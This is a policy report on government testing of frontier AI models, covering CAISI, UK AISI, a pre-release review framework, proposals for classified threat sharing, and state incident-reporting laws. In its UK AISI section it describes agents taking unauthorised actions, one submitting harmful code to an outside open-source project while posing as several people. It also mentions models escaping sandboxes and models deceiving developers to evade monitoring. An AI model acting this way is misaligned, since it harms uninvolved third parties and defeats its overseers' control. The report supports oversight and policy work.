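The Trump administration kept the 2024 agreements but renegotiated them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says that these agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI and that the new terms reflect the administration's priorities. CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and allow testing in classified environments. The month before, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed banks and governments.

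By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is an impressive number for a small office, but the announcement doesn't list the models or give the number of evaluations that led a developer to change something. The total may also include evaluations of models already on the market.

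The public can learn little about the agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. The page detailing the new agreements disappeared from the government's website soon after the May announcement. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that Reuters asked the Commerce Department and the White House why and got no immediate answer.

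CAISI can draw on other agencies' expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it set up in November 2024. The founding members included the Pentagon and the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. Members help design tests, carry out joint assessments, and lend equipment and specialists. For example, if a model gives a detailed answer about a dangerous chemical, CAISI can ask a chemist at a national laboratory whether the answer would work.

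This is convenient for developers, because CAISI acts as their main contact and they don't have to negotiate with each agency. But a company that signs an agreement with a standards institute may also be opening its model to people from the military and the intelligence agencies. Some of them may have reasons other than defence for being interested in a model that is good at breaking into computers.

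CAISI is also short of money and staff. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, told CNN that the center doesn't have the technical staff or computing power that large technology companies can put into rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements might help by giving it more resources. Those resources would also make CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost between $155 million and $275 million to set up and between $67 million and $155 million a year to run. Much of the argument for this spending concerns security. Some tests require the government to store a model's weights, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The proposed computing centre would be fairly small, perhaps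 a few hundred specialised processors, but it would have to withstand attacks by other states. Without such a centre, hosting the weights of the most capable models would carry an unacceptable risk of theft, and CAISI could not run some tests.

Under the same proposal, the White House would consider whether the enlarged centre needs an incident-reporting system with subpoena powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. Those powers would give the centre access to companies that refuse to cooperate, but they would also remove part of what is supposed to make developers comfortable with CAISI.

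### The pre-release framework of Executive Order 14409

The executive order of June 2026 that created Gold Eagle also established a procedure for examining models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computers, and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with CISA, White House advisers and others.

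A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Because the partners' early access follows the government's, the public may have to wait considerably longer than 30 days.

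Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This should reassure developers somewhat, but the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. It doesn't affect their powers under other laws, such as the export controls the government used against Anthropic's models that same month. Like most executive orders, this one also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials mishandled a developer's model, the developer would have to rely on some other law or on the terms it had negotiated.

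The order adopts the institute's method but gives the institute a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. But an extra assessor would take time, and the government has only 30 days.

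Officials finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to invited companies the next day. Industry had already seen a draft and sent back changes. Nobody at the meeting was allowed to scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that attended have been working largely from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September.

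Some of the contents have come out anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither of those last two criteria is clearly defined. One person involved told Axios that the government was in effect saying to industry, "you know what I mean". During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several agencies will take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished product. This makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but it leaves developers less time to fix serious problems.

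The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, but this may change. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Even then, the framework would have little influence over Chinese developers, who publish some of the most capable open models. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

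If that is right, it also complicates the argument that companies cooperate because the testers can't punish them. A developer may submit its model because it wants government contracts, or because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The phrase goes too far, since a developer can still lawfully release a model without a review. But an informal expectation is hard to challenge, especially if the company has never seen it in writing.

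People who want stricter rules dislike the secrecy as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable federal standards, argued in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Companies outside the meeting may decline to take part because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. By 10 September the White House had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

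The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Congressional Research Service adds that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that major developers could decline to take part. So far there is no public evidence of how many models have gone through the framework's process or what it has found.

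### The British institute and its August findings

UK AISI does much the same work as CAISI, also by agreement with developers. It describes its purpose as helping governments understand AI's risks and helping developers make their systems more secure. CAISI does both but must also assess how American AI compares with that of other countries.

The British institute, UK AISI, has had far more money than CAISI. It started with £100 million (about $125 million). The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of UK AISI's, although a starting fund and an annual budget aren't quite the same thing. UK AISI has used its money to assemble a team that includes specialists in biosecurity and in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool AI systems.

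UK AISI has also been willing to publish findings that embarrass a developer, including some in August 2026 that were awkward for the institute too. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. The institute had deliberately given them access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project outside the test and posed as several different people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

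A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The behaviour occurred in about 8 per cent of runs under known conditions, mostly with one model, and other testers can try to repeat the result. UK AISI said that the conditions did not reflect commercial use, so the figures can't show how often a paying customer's agent would behave this way. If the open-source project had reported the same event, it could have described only one strange contribution from some unfamiliar accounts, and it might never have learned that an AI agent was behind them.

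But the project had not agreed to take part in a test, and the code stayed out because someone outside the test refused it. A testing institute can cause the kind of incident it is trying to prevent, particularly when it removes a model's safeguards and connects the model to the internet. Testers can reduce this risk by using a closed copy of the internet, but an agent that behaves well there may behave differently on the real internet.

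Anthropic acknowledged the episode the same month and said that failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring as part of a wider review of security tests involving real systems. The institute's transcripts provided evidence beyond the published summary, and a separate review of them was still pending in September. The transcripts are probably more valuable to a developer than the summary, because its engineers can look for where an agent left its task and what it was trying to do.

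### How lessons reach developers who were not tested

An institute can test only a limited number of models, and most developers will never be asked to submit one, so they have to learn from what the testers publish. The clearest American example of such a publication is the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance draws partly on CAISI's own experience of testing frontier models securely. Members of a NIST consortium also commented on the document.

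Much of the advice concerns the environment in which a developer trains or tests an agent. According to National Law Review, operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in that environment. They should give an agent access only to what it needs, use computers they can discard afterwards, and allow connections only to a short list of approved addresses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes further precautions, such as planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Operators should have a plan for shutting agents down when the monitoring fails, and should preserve the model and its environment for investigators. Senior managers should be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes.

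A small developer could follow most of this guidance without ever speaking to CAISI, but it would not learn which attack had just defeated a competitor's safeguards, because general guidance has to leave that out. Developers' own accounts can fill some of the gap. When Anthropic described the types of weakness that government testers had found in its classifiers, other companies could check their own classifiers for the same weaknesses. But they had to wait until Anthropic published, and attackers may have been trying the same methods on them in the meantime.

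Institutes can also give away their tools. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open-source code. A developer with no ties to the institute can use Inspect to test its own models, and outside researchers can check the results with the same program. Open release works well for tests that don't depend on secret material. A test of knowledge about nuclear weapons can't be published, because the questions might help someone build a weapon.

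The international network of institutes extends this to other governments. At its first meeting, members discussed a joint test in which several institutes had examined Meta's Llama 3.1. Such exercises help institutes discover whether their results differ because the model behaves differently in, for example, another language, or because they set up the test differently. Llama was a convenient choice because it is open, whereas every institute needs the developer's permission to test a closed model.

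### When access depends on consent

Developers can refuse to let UK AISI test a model before release. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026, although American organisations had access. This was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

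Later that month, OpenAI was affected too. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the report when ITPro published its article.

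The timing was especially awkward for Mythos 5.1, because UK AISI had just reported on its predecessor's behaviour and an obvious next step was to test whether the new model did better. Anthropic ran its own simulations instead. Ticong reports that the company found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The improvement may well be real, but the institute that had documented the problem couldn't check the result before the release, when further fixes would have been most useful.

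Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that a legal power would not have produced the same access. A law could require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to require the developer's engineers to build special versions of it, explain where they think it is weak and meet the testers every week for months. The 2025 work depended on that kind of help. A company acting under compulsion might provide only what the law required.

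They can also point out that a refusal gets noticed. The Financial Times reported Anthropic's decision within days, and the company faced questions about it. Such publicity is some deterrent, but only if outsiders find out. If a developer grants access but quietly limits it, by withholding the unprotected version or cutting a month of testing to a week, perhaps only the testers will know. They may be reluctant to complain because they need an invitation to test the next model, and the same worry could tempt them to soften their findings.

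It seems to me an unavoidable limitation that testing by consent produces the best information about the developers who cooperate most.

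## The case for a classified exchange with developers

A government tester can find out whether a model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Judging whether the explanation would help anyone make a weapon is harder, because that depends on what the people attempting it already know and where they are stuck. Intelligence agencies sometimes have this information, but they keep it secret because publishing it would alert a foreign government that it is being monitored. Supporters of a classified exchange argue that the most useful information officials could give a developer is of this kind, and that it can't be shared in an ISAC bulletin or a published guideline.

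In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman makes the argument mainly about biological weapons. Hersman, now at the research organisation GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. She points out that cyberattacks are common enough to give companies plenty of cases to learn from and established ways of warning each other, while biological attacks are so rare that a developer has almost nothing to study. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which advanced models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but adds that it measured knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon. A developer has to estimate how far that knowledge is from that ability, and the best evidence may be in classified files on foreign weapons programmes.

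The other main subject is theft. A developer can see that someone has tried to get into its servers, but not that a foreign intelligence service has ordered its staff to obtain a particular model, or which employees the service plans to approach. Developers need this kind of warning early because, as CSET notes, it could take years to build defences that keep a foreign state away from a model's weights while many untrusted people use the model.

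Outsiders cannot check how much useful knowledge the agencies hold, so the argument is hard to assess. The best public evidence is a case in which government scientists found a way to share part of what they knew.

### How nuclear secrets became a filter

Many people have good reasons to ask a chatbot about radioactive materials. A student may want to know how a reactor works, and a patient may want to know what a radioactive tracer will do to her. A filter that blocked every mention of radioactive materials would fail them both, and would miss a weapons builder who avoided the blocked terms. Nuclear weapons designers are the people best able to distinguish a worrying question from an innocent one, but they are not allowed to explain to an AI company how they do it.

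Anthropic had been letting the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, test its models. In August 2025 the company announced that the two had jointly built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

Government experts wrote a list of signs that a conversation was about making a nuclear weapon rather than about energy, medicine or history. They kept the list general enough for people without access to nuclear secrets to read. Anthropic's staff then turned it into instructions for the classifier. Sharing real conversations with the NNSA, a nuclear weapons agency, would have broken Anthropic's promises to its users, so the staff made up several hundred to test the classifier. The NNSA compared the classifier's results with those its experts expected, and Anthropic adjusted the instructions where the two differed.

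In these preliminary tests, the classifier labelled about 96 per cent of the conversations correctly. It flagged 94.8 per cent of the conversations about weapons and none of the harmless ones.

The figures are encouraging, but they come from a small test that the builders designed themselves. The classifier missed about one weapons conversation in twenty, and a determined user could keep rewording his question to get past it. It raised no false alarms, but if a classifier flags none of a hundred harmless conversations, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, many students who ask a popular chatbot about nuclear physics would come under suspicion. Anthropic said that the classifier was also working well on real conversations, but did not give a comparable detection rate.

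Still, the classifier shows that a developer can use secret expertise without possessing it. Intelligence officers have long used tear lines for this purpose. The text below a classified report's tear line is a less sensitive version that may go to more people. Anthropic's engineers could likewise act on the NNSA's list of signs without learning the secrets behind it.

Nuclear weapons were probably an easy case. Their physics changes slowly, so one list can serve for years, and other developers could use it too. A warning that a certain group will try to steal a model next week is useful for only a few days, and its source is harder to hide. If the developer closes the group's accounts the morning after an agency hears about the plan, the group may guess that someone has been reading its messages, however little the agency told the developer.

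### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

The NNSA and Anthropic arranged their exchange for one company and one kind of weapon. Hersman wants a permanent institution, called an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and developers would combine what they know about several kinds of weapon. She would start with biological risks and add other subjects and participants later. The ISACs would still handle ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and CAISI would still handle unclassified testing.

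The centre's staff would exchange threat information with companies every day and write joint assessments of the danger. They would run classified evaluations of models with other agencies and give developers a regular place to report suspicious users. They would also advise on whether publishing particular research would help a weapons builder, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

Suppose the foreign group that kept office hours stopped asking for malicious code and began asking how to keep a toxin stable. The developer's staff would see a few odd questions from accounts they already distrusted. At the fusion centre, an employee on loan from the developer could show the questions to an analyst who had followed the group's government for years. The analyst might recognise a problem that the government's weapons scientists had been unable to solve. They could then write a short description of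 what to look for, without revealing how the analyst knew, and the developer's engineers could add it to their filters that week.

The exchange can work only if someone from the developer takes part. Hersman accepts that clearing company staff will remain slow and that few will ever be cleared. She proposes a small core of experts with full clearances. For the most sensitive matters, officials would use one-time "read-ons", in which they tell one person a particular secret for a specific purpose. Everyone else would rely on tear lines and on rules that lower a document's classification after a set time.

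The centre would also need secure rooms and communications, and classified computers. An analyst can't put secret test questions to a model over the public internet, because they would end up in the developer's logs. Companies would share the costs and lend staff. Hersman suggests staff rotations like those of the National Guard and the US Digital Service to narrow the gap between government and industry pay.

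Companies would share only information relevant to a threat, such as patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk requests and the model's answers to them, findings about what a model can do, and evidence that foreigners had targeted the company. Hersman excludes proprietary information and user logs that identify people. She also wants barriers against using the shared information to punish the companies. A governing body with members from government and industry would ensure that the companies received something in return.

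Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An official inquiry had found that the government already held the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that it was scattered across agencies and nobody had put it together. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers draw the same lesson for AI and add that "need-to-know" rules tend to make officials overcautious about sharing. The counterterrorism centre brings together analysts from several agencies under legal rules that protect information about Americans, and Hersman wants similar rules for her centre.

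The comparison with the counterterrorism centre works well for rooms, clearances and legal oversight. It is less useful for governance, because that centre's partners are government agencies, while Hersman's would include companies that compete with each other and sell their models to some of the participating agencies. A developer with a seat on the governing body might push the centre to prioritise thefts from developers, which cost it money, over research on whether its own product helps poisoners. Hersman doesn't explain how the body would settle such a disagreement or specify which department would house the centre.

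Hersman does have a recent example of what happens without a fusion centre, the government's ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from 12 to 30 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the reason for the ban, which it described as a narrow way round the model's safeguards that didn't work in general. Hersman compares the episode to a pickup game in which the players make up the rules as they play. A fusion centre might have given both sides the same facts. It might not have changed the decision, since people can agree on how a safeguard failed and still disagree about how much it matters.

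### Three plans that put someone else in charge

Other research organisations want much the same exchange but would give the work to existing bodies. They disagree mainly over who should lead.

Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learns from companies and outside testers. The office would then send warnings to federal agencies and industry at several levels of classification. The NSA would extend its existing industry partnerships to developers and the data centres that store their weights, and offer them help detecting attacks. This arrangement could start sooner than Hersman's centre because the offices already exist. But Rosen and Covino say little about how companies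 would help run it, and a developer might end up mainly supplying information to the intelligence agencies.

CSET suggests a smaller step, which is to expand CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and let the Frontier Model Forum serve as a contact between its members and the national security agencies. It offers an AI ISAC as a more ambitious possibility. CSET is also the most worried about secrecy, warning that too much of it in government would create mistrust abroad and keep the rest of society from preparing. It still accepts that some findings about a model's abilities need careful handling, perhaps by CAISI or the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

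In a plan for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and raising its budget to $59.2 million a year. The White House's science office and the National Security Council would jointly run a working group to connect CAISI to the intelligence agencies. They put technical skill first because officials can make little use of a secret report about a model if they can't tell whether it makes sense. They also want the government to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing in case companies stop volunteering information, which neither Hersman nor Rosen and Covino propose.

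The choice of leader matters partly because each body could withhold information from the others. Intelligence officials would have the secrets but might not recognise which ones an engineer could use. CAISI's engineers would know what to ask for, but the agencies could still decline to tell them. Hersman proposes seating the two groups together. This is the most direct solution, but unlike the others it requires a new institution, new money and probably new law.

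### What Memorandum 11 ordered

President Trump had given the agencies a related task before Hersman published her proposal. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI to the military and intelligence agencies faster. Section 4(c) covers protecting the companies that make AI.

This clause gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the most advanced American AI. The officials were the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who was to work through the agency's AI Security Center. They were to consult the president's science adviser.

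The clause suggests that the partners could share threat intelligence, stage mock attacks on AI systems, vet personnel, protect data centres, and do security research that companies can't manage alone. The agencies could also give developers the kind of technical support they already give arms manufacturers. The four officials must form partnerships, but each of these activities is optional. An agreement about fences and guards at a data centre would satisfy the clause even if no one shared any intelligence.

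Section 4(c) also covers less than Hersman's centre would. It addresses outsiders who steal or copy a model but does not mention customers who use one to plan a biological attack. Hersman noticed this gap but still urged officials to include her centre in their work, arguing that the president's guidance focused too much on cybersecurity and treated partnerships as a series of one-off arrangements. The clause also does not limit what data companies may hand over or promise them protection if they do.

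The partnerships came with some pressure on the companies. Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies bars any supplier from being able to disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the combination as a way for the government to gain leverage over companies whose technology it can't match. A waiver lets agencies keep working for up to a year with a company that breaks the rules, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the permitted reasons. The drafters evidently expected that the government might still want a company's warnings after a contract dispute.

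### Warnings about distillation

Section 4(c) specifically names the threat of distillation, in which a company tries to match a competitor's model by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to produce smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a rival does it in secret, because the rival gets much of the benefit of their research and pays only for the questions.

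Physical security doesn't prevent distillation, since the copier uses the model's answers and the weights never leave the developer's servers. Each question may look like any other customer's. To detect the copying, the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts with different names are working through the same subjects in a suspiciously orderly way, and a careful copier will spread the work out to hide the pattern.

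In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese developers of sending millions of queries to American models to copy their abilities, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Government Executive (2026) reported that Memorandum 11 also directed officials to work with companies on security protocols to stop such copying. The White House science office has issued its own memorandum on such copying, and members of Congress have proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to a notice published with IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, both the science office's memorandum and the bill still have gaps.

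Developers may not have needed the government to tell them any of this, because the queries were in their own records. An agency can add who is behind the accounts. It may know that a small trading firm in a third country is buying access for a Chinese developer, and that the same people have just registered two more firms. It could give the American developer the three firms' names without revealing how it learned them, which would be a good use of a tear line. But a public accusation that names no accounts tells a developer little it didn't already know, and there seems to be no public case in which a government tip stopped a distillation campaign.

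### What existed after the deadline

By early December 2026, two months after the deadline, none of the four officials appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c). This is only weak evidence that there were none, because agencies don't always publicize such agreements and the memorandum has a classified annex that may contain more about them.

The NSA had been building relationships with developers for years. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already worked with more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies when The Washington Times (2024) interviewed the center's head, Kristina Walter. She wanted a few select partnerships with AI developers, in which the agency would share what it knew about foreign states attacking AI companies or misusing their models, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. She also planned to publish joint advisories with them.

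In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that there were many conversations with the companies building the most advanced models, and that the agency wanted access to all the models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't name the companies or say whether any had shown the agency an unreleased model.

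The different kinds of access matter to a developer deciding how much to tell the NSA, because the agency is also a customer with its own uses for the models. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the NSA has been testing a version of Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks, and testing how well it finds weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A developer that reports a new hacking ability in its model may be both warning the NSA of a danger and telling it about a useful tool.

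ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the NSA was due to begin a reorganisation in October 2026 and complete it in January 2027, creating a mission centre for AI. The CIA opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for industry, and it has talked to Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The office is meant to get good technology for the agency, so it is not much use to a developer looking for warnings about threats.

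The clearest sign of a working exchange came at the start of December, when the NSA responded to mathematical discoveries that AI developers had reported to the government. The discoveries affect the security of some encryption systems now in use. The NSA issued an advisory telling agencies that run national security systems to move to stronger encryption, and to isolate and monitor whatever they couldn't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement with CISA and the national cyber director, the NSA said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others publicly supported the advice.

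The agencies had consulted technology companies before they reached that judgement. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare. He wrote that he had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that he couldn't give all the details yet.

So developers can take a sensitive discovery to the government, and the government can act on it, without a fusion centre. But Hersman cares most about knowledge moving the other way, from government to developers. In this case the companies had the secret and wanted everyone to upgrade. An agency that knows how a foreign laboratory makes its toxins has no such reason to spread the news, and would find it harder to tell a developer what to do without revealing why.

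Jay Clayton may be the official best placed to build a permanent channel. He is the Director of National Intelligence, whose office Rosen and Covino would put in charge, and he also heads the White House task force on AI. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said in October that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and that the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when task force members met six of the companies on 3 December, they set dates for internal controls and outside auditors and discussed the encryption findings. The published account of the meeting mentions no plan for a classified exchange.

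### Clearances and foreign colleagues

Even a well-designed exchange would reach only a few people inside each company. Suppose one cleared employee learns that a foreign service has found a way into the type of server her company uses. She isn't allowed to tell the engineers who maintain the servers, and if she asks them to replace a particular part without saying why, they may reasonably give the request the lowest priority. Her clearance helps only if she can get permission to tell them something, which is why Hersman treats tear lines as essential.

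Another reply is to bring outside experts to the classified material instead of sending the material to companies. Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of specialists whom the government would clear in advance and call up as temporary employees. Memorandum 11 directed officials to begin setting up a similar reserve of AI talent from outside government. A reservist can examine secret material in a government building and help officials write instructions that a company can use. She then returns to a job at one of a few competing developers, so the government would need firm rules about what she may do with what she has seen.

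Foreign employees are a harder problem, because developers recruit researchers worldwide but Hersman expects cleared staff to be US citizens. The person best able to judge a technical warning may therefore be ineligible to hear it. Hersman says that sharing sensitive information widely inside these companies would be neither realistic nor appropriate, particularly where they employ foreigners.

A criminal case in the autumn of 2026 gave this worry some support. The FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that people used the room to discuss confidential research and dealings with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton cited the case as a warning about espionage but did not say that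 a foreign state was behind it. If the allegations are true, they are a good reason to hold classified conversations in a secure government building. They are weak evidence about foreign researchers in general, and citizenship does not guarantee discretion.

Some developers may not want to take part. Egan, Michaels and Withers report that lawyers advised one developer against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments because of possible liability and regulation. Hersman adds that export-control rules can make it a crime to pass on a finding about weapons, so a developer may be safer saying nothing. She hopes a formal centre would settle who may receive such findings, but concedes that Congress may have to change the law first.

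### When user data reaches an intelligence agency

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their politics. They would be alarmed to learn that a developer was passing their conversations to the NSA, and a classified exchange would make that hard for them to find out.

Hersman's main safeguard is to keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. She would also separate the centre from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement, and adopt the counterterrorism centre's legal protections for Americans. These safeguards are more definite than anything in section 4(c). Memorandum 11 bars the agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". But this promise covers how agencies use AI and doesn't specify which of a company's records they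 may receive. In August, Kosiba gave an assurance that a human would always check the NSA's work for compliance with the law, but that too was about the agency's own use of models.

It would also be difficult to keep to Hersman's limit. A high-risk request that mentions the user's laboratory or current project can identify the user even after the developer removes the name. Some exchanges also depend on identifying people. The NNSA could help build a nuclear filter without seeing any real conversations, but to tell a developer who was behind the accounts that kept to office hours, an agency would need addresses, payment details or other information that could identify particular people. Some of those people may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

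## The case for compulsory reporting

A developer whose own agents have broken into another company could face a lawsuit or lose a contract if it describes what happened. Reporting through ISACs, testing institutes or a classified exchange is voluntary. Supporters of compulsory reporting expect developers to keep quiet when a report would harm them most, which is often when others most need the information.

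Egan and colleagues think this problem will get worse. When they wrote in November 2025, voluntary commitments to share information with the federal government were already running into difficulty, and they expected the commitments to fall short as companies had more to lose from openness. A developer could keep answering officials' calls while saying less about any finding that might delay a product.

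A company that volunteers information can decide what outsiders may look into. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let independent researchers investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI also limited them to an 18-day period in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May.

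In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that compulsory reporting would be fairer. They say a company that volunteers bad news attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. If every developer had to report, candour would no longer put a company at a disadvantage, and silence would be easier to interpret. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that several developers, including Meta, had disclosed no escapes, which didn't mean that none had happened, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

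### What the three laws require

California was the first American state to require such reports. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to advise on a new one, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. He signed the result in September 2025. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

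- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

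Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53 require actual harm. A foreign state could steal the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would have no duty under the act to report the theft until someone was hurt. The legislature set a lower threshold in the part of the same act that protects employees who raise concerns, where the definition also includes a theft that leads only to property damage.

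The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a rewritten one in March 2026. The rewrite brought the act close to California's law, and parts of its findings repeat California's almost word for word. Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically.

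The main difference between the New York and California laws is the deadline. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a duty to report only if an incident had definitely happened. Legislators held out for 72 hours and for a duty that begins when the developer reasonably believes there has been an incident, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The lower threshold may matter more than the shorter deadline. In the days after a strange event, a developer often can't tell whether its model deceived it or a monitoring tool failed. It may already have to report its suspicion in New York, while in California it can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident.

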